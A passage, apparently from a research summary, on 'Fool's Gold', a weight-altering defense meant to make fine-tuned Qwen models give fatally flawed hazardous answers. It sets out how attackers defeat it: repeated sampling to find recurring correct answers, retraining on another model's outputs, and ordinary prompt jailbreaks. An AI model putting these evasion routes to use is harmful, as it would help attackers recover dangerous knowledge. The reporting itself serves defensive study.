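A patient attacker could thus recover most of what Qwen3.5-27B knows, because its correct answers recur while its errors vary. The judge may also have overstated the defense's effect. A human expert confirmed 86 percent of the flaws the judge had found but was stricter about the answers it had passed, including those from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halves the gain from the defense.

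An attacker with outside information has a further advantage. Retraining the altered Qwen3-14B on unverified answers from another model cut its share of fatally flawed answers from 83 to 30 percent. The defense also works only if no undefended version of the model is public, so it suits only new releases.

Fool's Gold does nothing against ordinary jailbreaks, which don't change the weights and so don't trigger the wrong answers. When Russinovich jailbroke the defended Qwen3-14B with prompts, 18.6 percent of its answers were fatally flawed, about the same as for the original model. A developer would still need another defense against prompt-based attacks.

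A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. Reviewers judged that 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who download an altered copy in good faith could also receive confident falsehoods. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and writes that a release would need a notice warning users about altered versions.
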